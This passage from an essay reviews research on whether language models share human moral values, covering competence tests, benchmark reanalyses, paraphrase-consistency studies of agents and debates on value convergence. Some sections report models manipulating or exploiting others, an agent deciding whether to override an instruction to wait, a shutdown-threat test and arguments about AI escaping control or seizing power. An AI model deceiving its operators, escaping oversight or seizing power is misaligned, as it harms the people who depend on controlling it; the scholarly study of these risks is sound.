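The premise about verdicts is the best supported, at least for clear cases and average American opinion. Models match human judgments less closely on contested cases, for non-Western populations, and when researchers change a few words in a scenario. Recall of published scenarios cannot explain all of the agreement, because correlations stayed high on newly written scenarios. But as Snoswell and colleagues point out, most evaluations test whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen cases, which leaves the other four premises open.

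### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a co-author, explains the difference in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. A model performs well if its moral answers are acceptable. It is competent if it reaches acceptable answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. For example, if a competent model advises someone not to read a partner's private messages, it does so because of the partner's privacy, not merely because similar questions in its training text had that answer.

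Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare predicting people's moral judgments with predicting their answers to mathematical questions. A system that perfectly predicted those answers would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be competent at mathematics.

Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle to testing competence the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarizes it as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but lacks stable commitments. Fluent language makes the imitation persuasive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind humanlike language, as people see faces in clouds. The paper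 adds that attributing a psychological capacity to a model is not always a mistake.

Haas and colleagues propose making imitation harder by giving models unfamiliar cases, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father also becomes a half-brother. Researchers would then vary the details to test whether a model's verdict changes only when it should. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week shouldn't matter. Researchers would also repeat each question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. May doesn't think current models are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

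Such tests also suggest a reply to the facsimile problem. People often give reasons that do not explain their own judgments, and nobody can observe another person's reasons directly. We attribute reasons to people partly because their verdicts change when the relevant facts change and stay the same when only irrelevant facts do. If a model's verdicts followed this pattern across a wide range of new cases, we would have little reason to think it was only imitating moral judgment.

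### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested six models on five parts of moral reasoning: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and naming further information that would help. In the first experiment, the models and a group of lay people responded to 12 vignettes from earlier research. For each vignette, the team used the best of several lay responses and each model's first response. Another 590 people then compared these responses in pairs, answering questions that called both writers "participants". No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

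But published vignettes make it easier for the model to identify what matters morally, because their writers leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "save" that show what is at stake. For the second experiment, the team therefore used 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. They recruited 586 new judges.

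The table shows how often a judge would rate each model's response better than the lay response at identifying the relevant features. The percentages come from the team's log-odds estimates (β), converted with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). For example, GPT-4o's estimate of 0.33 in the first experiment becomes 58%.

| Model | Published vignettes | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
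| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that current tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. Models did worse at noticing and weighing morally relevant features in the new stories, but the drop was modest. On those stories, no model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The second experiment also changed the familiarity of the cases, the amount of irrelevant detail and the judges, who were now mostly British instead of North American, so it can't show which of these caused the drop. GPT-4o had rewritten the new stories, which may have helped OpenAI's two models. Professional philosophers did no better than lay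 people, so the judges' preferences may not reliably detect differences in moral skill.

Lazar, who worked on that study, later reached a more favorable view of newer models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalyzed a benchmark of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents this benchmark as a test of whether models reason coherently about morality or only comply on the surface. Strong models' written analyses had scored only about 60% to 75% on it.

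Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays. When models also wrote checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 71% for its essays. Even Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, covered 81%.

They also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, for example by combining several demands. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

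This is good evidence that models know which considerations people find relevant. It is weaker evidence of moral judgment, because a checklist can include the decisive consideration without identifying it as decisive. More general criteria are also easier to meet. On the rewritten benchmark, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test hardly separates weak models from strong ones. The models' checklists had more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers', but nearly half of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an answer suggests concrete steps.

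The two studies are compatible, since a model may list the right considerations when asked for them and still overlook them in a story crowded with other details. Neither study shows that the considerations a model lists determine its verdict, and Zhu and Lazar leave that question open. The mismatch between models' reasoning and their later explanations in trolley problems is a reason to doubt that they do.

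### New wordings, new cases and real conduct

If moral reasons determine a model's choices, rewording a case should not change those choices. Libert and colleagues tested this with nine leading models acting as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, a monitoring agent discovers a chemical leak and must either intervene at once or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's assistant can answer a question about data privacy directly or only link to the policy.

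The team wrote each case at five levels of seriousness, with five paraphrases of each level. The extra cost to the elderly customer, for example, rose from a trivial fee to half a month's pension. They ran each of the 25 versions 100 times.

They did not decide in advance which action was right. Instead, they set four conditions for a coherent policy:

- Rewording the case does not change the choice.
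- As the stakes rise, the choice may change once but does not switch back and forth.
- The model usually makes the same choice when the case is identical.
- In versions where everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model chooses that option.

No model met these conditions across all three jobs. In the most extreme case, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points.

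A 99-point shift means that the model nearly always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Random variation could not produce this, although a slight change of emphasis might tip a model that was close to indifferent. The shift is also the largest among many comparisons. The team designed the dilemmas to have two defensible answers, and nobody gave people the same paraphrases. Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents, but three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. Still, a good choice under one wording is clearly not enough evidence that a model will choose well under another.

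Two agents with the same values may still apply them differently to new cases. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice may not settle the answer, and there may be no objectively correct way to extend it. People may still want AI systems to extend it by methods that humans would endorse. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be capable of this, and is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to do it. He doesn't think they have to match humans exactly, since two people with slightly different concepts of honesty can both be honest when it matters.

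Evidence about conduct is mixed. Models did no better work when it served outcomes they preferred, and only some of their training in good behavior carried over from conversations to actions. People also often fail to act on their moral beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about what such failures mean. Internalists hold that moral judgments are motivating by nature, so someone who never has any motivation at all to avoid stealing does not really judge it wrong. Externalists think someone can sincerely judge stealing wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it. If internalists are right, a model whose verdicts never influenced its actions would not be making moral judgments, so it would not agree with people about morality even if all its answers matched theirs.

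### The shared-origin objection

If very different minds independently reached the same moral views, there would be reason to expect the agreement to last. Something, perhaps moral truth or the demands of living together, would seem to be leading them to the same conclusions. Language models work very differently from human brains, but they learn from human text, and developers then train them toward answers that people approve of. Their agreement with people is therefore not independent, so it doesn't give the same reason to expect it to last.

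Suppose independent minds would agree on a moral view 50% of the time if something drew them all toward it, and 1% of the time if nothing did. Seeing them agree would multiply the odds that something does by 50. A model trained on people's answers might agree with people 95% of the time either way, so its agreement would leave the odds unchanged.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives an example that helps explain why. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, a model that condemns cruelty may be right, but its answer adds no independent support if training would have produced that answer whether or not it was right. Agreement among models has the same weakness,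 since companies train them on much of the same text.

One forum writer tried to avoid this problem by inventing a case on which people have no established view. Models were asked whether a mining company should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labor. The writer presented this as a business decision with no legal risk and told the models to reason from first principles. An answer counted as "converged" if it rejected the proposal on moral grounds. Llama 3.1 8B met this standard in 50% of trials, Llama 3.3 70B in 55%, Llama 4 Scout in 70% and Qwen 3 32B in 80%. GPT-OSS 120B refused every time. The results were similar when the writer threatened to shut the model down unless it recommended the proposal.

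The paper reports 180 trials, though its tables add up to 200, and describes its evidence as inconclusive. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, the models differ in much more than reasoning ability, and the writer alone classified the answers. More importantly, the case is a thinly disguised version of slavery, which is condemned at length in the models' training text. One failure is more informative than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B correctly inferred that the aliens had interests, then recommended exploiting those interests for the company's benefit. A model can therefore recognize a morally relevant fact without treating it as a moral reason.

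#### Shared origin as a ground for hope

The objection shows that models' agreement is weak evidence about minds in general, but not that the agreement is fragile. Siblings raised in the same home do not provide independent evidence for their parents' religion by agreeing about it, but they are more likely than two strangers to keep agreeing.

The researcher known as davidad, who directs a safe AI program at the British funding agency ARIA, makes a similar argument in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He thinks it crucial that today's leading models processed human literature before they began to optimize for goals. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, which learned to win games without human literature and which he describes as a cold, amoral optimizer.

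In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares training with evolution. Natural selection could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had that concept. Models, by contrast, acquire concepts such as honesty and harm early in training, so later training can build on them. But as Carlsmith notes, a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

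Human text also contains a lot of cruelty and deceit, so a model's values depend partly on what post-training selects. The forum post *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* offers some evidence about this. It responds to views like the one in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which calls today's AIs "really nice and somewhat naive" and argues that they are coming to do what people intend.

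*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reasons that if models tended toward good values by themselves, they would resist changes for the worse and welcome changes for the better, and would do so more strongly for moral traits than for abilities. To test this, the study asked 22 models from five companies how they would feel about being modified to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as honesty.

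All the models opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. But when the author rated how desirable each trait was for safety, the correlation between those ratings and how much a model wanted each trait ranged from 0.73 for GPT-5-Mini to 0.04 for Grok 4.1. The author concludes that good values are probably something most developers aim for, rather than something models develop naturally.

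These are answers to hypothetical questions, which may not predict behavior. For example, GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative, although critics have described it as flattering and manipulative. The author alone scored the traits and treated willingness to accept human control as desirable, so a model that preferred autonomy scored lower. The models may also have responded to how pleasant a word sounds. Controlling for this turned the Grok models' correlations negative and weakened those of other companies' models by 31% to 77%. Finally, a developer that trains a model away from good values shows only that training can overcome any natural pull toward them, not that no such pull exists. The results are still a reason to doubt that learning from human text alone is enough to secure lasting agreement.

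### Whether reflection would preserve agreement

Longer reasoning has so far had mixed effects on models' agreement with people, but the models in those experiments reasoned for minutes at most. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to share the same moral views even if they could reflect for far longer with help from advanced AI. Several of their reasons also apply to agreement between people and models.

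Much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want people to be healthy. If they had much more power to reshape lives, the first might aim for a uniform bliss in which people have few preferences left to satisfy. The second would see little value in that. Most experiments with models are about ordinary goods and harms, so they cannot detect disagreements that would appear only if someone had that much power.

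Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A model's agreement may likewise begin as a response to training pressure, but views that begin this way can become sincere.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten meters must still be close together, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, the distance between them grows from 17 centimeters to about 1.7 miles. Similarly, a model that agrees with people today might disagree with them after both have reflected much more.

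Ethics also leaves many questions open, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why different people would settle them in the same way after reflection. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brains or machines produce them most efficiently. One might also trust intuitions while the other prefers simple theories. Suppose there were ten open questions with three reasonable answers each, and people settled them independently and at random. Two people would agree on about a third of the questions on average, but their chance of agreeing on all ten would be 1 in 59,049.

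How much this matters depends on how much agreement is necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse need nearly complete agreement because they believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible. Two people can share deep values in the ordinary sense with much less agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think compromise might satisfy both sides where views differ. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society that has both.

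#### Moral truth and starting points

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people may fail to agree on moral conclusions or to act on them, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, reflection is more likely to lead everyone to the same beliefs, but the truth may be so strange that people would not want to act on it, or would prefer not to learn it. If morality instead depends on each person's attitudes, people will find it easier to accept their own conclusions but have less reason to reach the same ones.

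The question can also be asked without taking a side on moral truth. Reflection might lead minds from almost any starting point, including aliens and AIs, to the same values. Or it might do so only for minds that start as close together as two humans do. In the second case, whether a model would converge with humans depends on whether training on human text brings it close enough. Current measurements cannot settle this, because nobody knows how close is close enough or which of the measured differences would grow with reflection.

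davidad is more hopeful. He pictures values as a landscape with a basin, in which reflection leads downhill from many starting points to the same place. In this picture, small differences between models and people shrink over time, whereas in the picture of two walkers on a plain they grow. He expects independent minds to agree on principles such as compassion, non-coercion and the relief of suffering, and he believes that current models are already "in the right basin".

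He bases his case partly on his impression of how well recent models understand human values, and partly on an unusual metaphysical theory that ethical ways of living are those favored by the largest coalition of minds across many possible universes. Few people will accept that theory, and no experiment has tested whether the basin exists. He puts the remaining risk at 5% to 8%, which he considers unacceptable.

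His view is also less reassuring than it may seem to people who want models to keep today's human values. He thinks human culture is a good starting point but very far from the bottom of the basin, and he does not want recognizably human systems to keep control of the distant future. He expects that people and AIs would both change until they agreed. A model could therefore be on the right path by his standard while moving away from current public opinion.

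### What a divergence can show

Likewise, a measured difference between models and people may not reflect a deep difference in values. It can come from the wording of a question or from refusals, as with GPT-4o's apparent reluctance to pull the lever in the trolley problem. Oh and Demberg attribute some of a small Llama 2 model's poor results to its inability to follow the instructions consistently.

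People and models may also share values but disagree about facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A researcher who asked a model and the public only for verdicts would record a factual disagreement like this as a moral one.

Other differences do reflect values, but people may hold those values too. A model that does not favor athletes over obese people, or that gives two patients an equal chance of a kidney, departs from average human choices because it is more impartial. Whether such a model agrees with people depends on whether researchers compare it with the choices people make or with the principles people would defend.

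A difference between a model's judgments and people's would be stronger evidence of alien values if it persisted across wordings and formats, the model had a real chance to answer, and the model and the people accepted the same facts. The model's choice would also have to rest on considerations that people did not recognize as reasons, even after an explanation. A preference for more paperclips over fewer deaths would qualify. Most of the differences that researchers have reported fall far short of this standard, though few studies were designed to test for such a difference.

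### Whether safety requires shared values

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI systems with strange motives, and that a superintelligent system would use its power to create a world that people would find worthless. If they are right, even small differences between the values of models and people could be catastrophic in a sufficiently powerful AI.

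Carlsmith accepts that a system relentlessly pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals could have this result. But he argues that developers can instead aim for systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as deceiving their operators or escaping their control. A system could reliably reject these actions without sharing people's vision of a good future. He compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes on some unusual pictures that would never fool a person.

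On this view, a model's answers to trolley problems matter less for safety than whether it refuses every opportunity to seize power. Matching public opinion on moral questions, even perfectly, is neither necessary nor sufficient for that refusal.

Carlsmith thinks that alien motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, and that a system with certain long-term goals might look for harmful actions that its rules do not quite exclude. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems with alien motives to reject opportunities for power when those systems are smarter than people.

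His essay on philosophy adds a case in which safety does require fairly humanlike judgment. An advanced system might predict that people will approve a plan under one description and reject it under another. It cannot identify the manipulative description just by asking them, because how it asks will also influence their answer. It would have to extend the human concept of manipulation by itself, in a way that people would endorse.

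### Whether people set the right standard

Even if a model did agree deeply with people, this would be good only if people's values were good enough. Dale and Saad point out that humanity includes sadists and has a poor moral record, so aligning powerful AI systems with human preferences might cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one. They distinguish several kinds of values that developers could aim for, each with its own difficulty:

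| Kind of target | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | What people want, or would want if fully informed | People may want terrible things |
| Procedural | The result of a referendum | The result depends on who takes part and how their votes count |
| Directly moral | Acting with compassion and wisdom | People disagree about which moral description is correct |
| Indirectly moral | Whatever the true moral theory requires | Developers cannot easily define or measure it |

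Almost all the experiments compare models with people's preferences, because researchers can measure these with surveys and choices. As Dale and Saad write, aligning AI with preferences isn't correct just because it is easier to carry out. The right target for alignment may also depend on the system's role. A personal assistant that affects only its user might reasonably follow that user's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on any one person's wishes.

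Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with arguments from evolution. Many human values evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Different philosophers have used this argument against egoism, the desire for retribution and the tendency to value humans above other animals. Joshua Greene has used it against deontological judgments. If Greene is right, a reasoning model that recommends pushing the man off the footbridge may be departing from people's views in the right direction.

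These arguments are very controversial. Some philosophers object that the arguments would undermine too many other beliefs. Others hold that moral facts depend on human attitudes, in which case values can have an evolutionary origin without being mistaken. A similar argument applies to models, because training rewards answers that graders approve of, whether or not they are true. When a model and the public disagree, the origins of their views therefore don't by themselves show that either is right.

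Dale and Saad favor a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views influence an AI system's decisions instead of one set of preferences controlling them. They say the arguments from evolution could matter even if unsound, because they can affect how confident developers should be in different moral views. A system built this way would sometimes depart from majority opinion by design, and a study that scored it only by agreement with the public would count those departures as errors.
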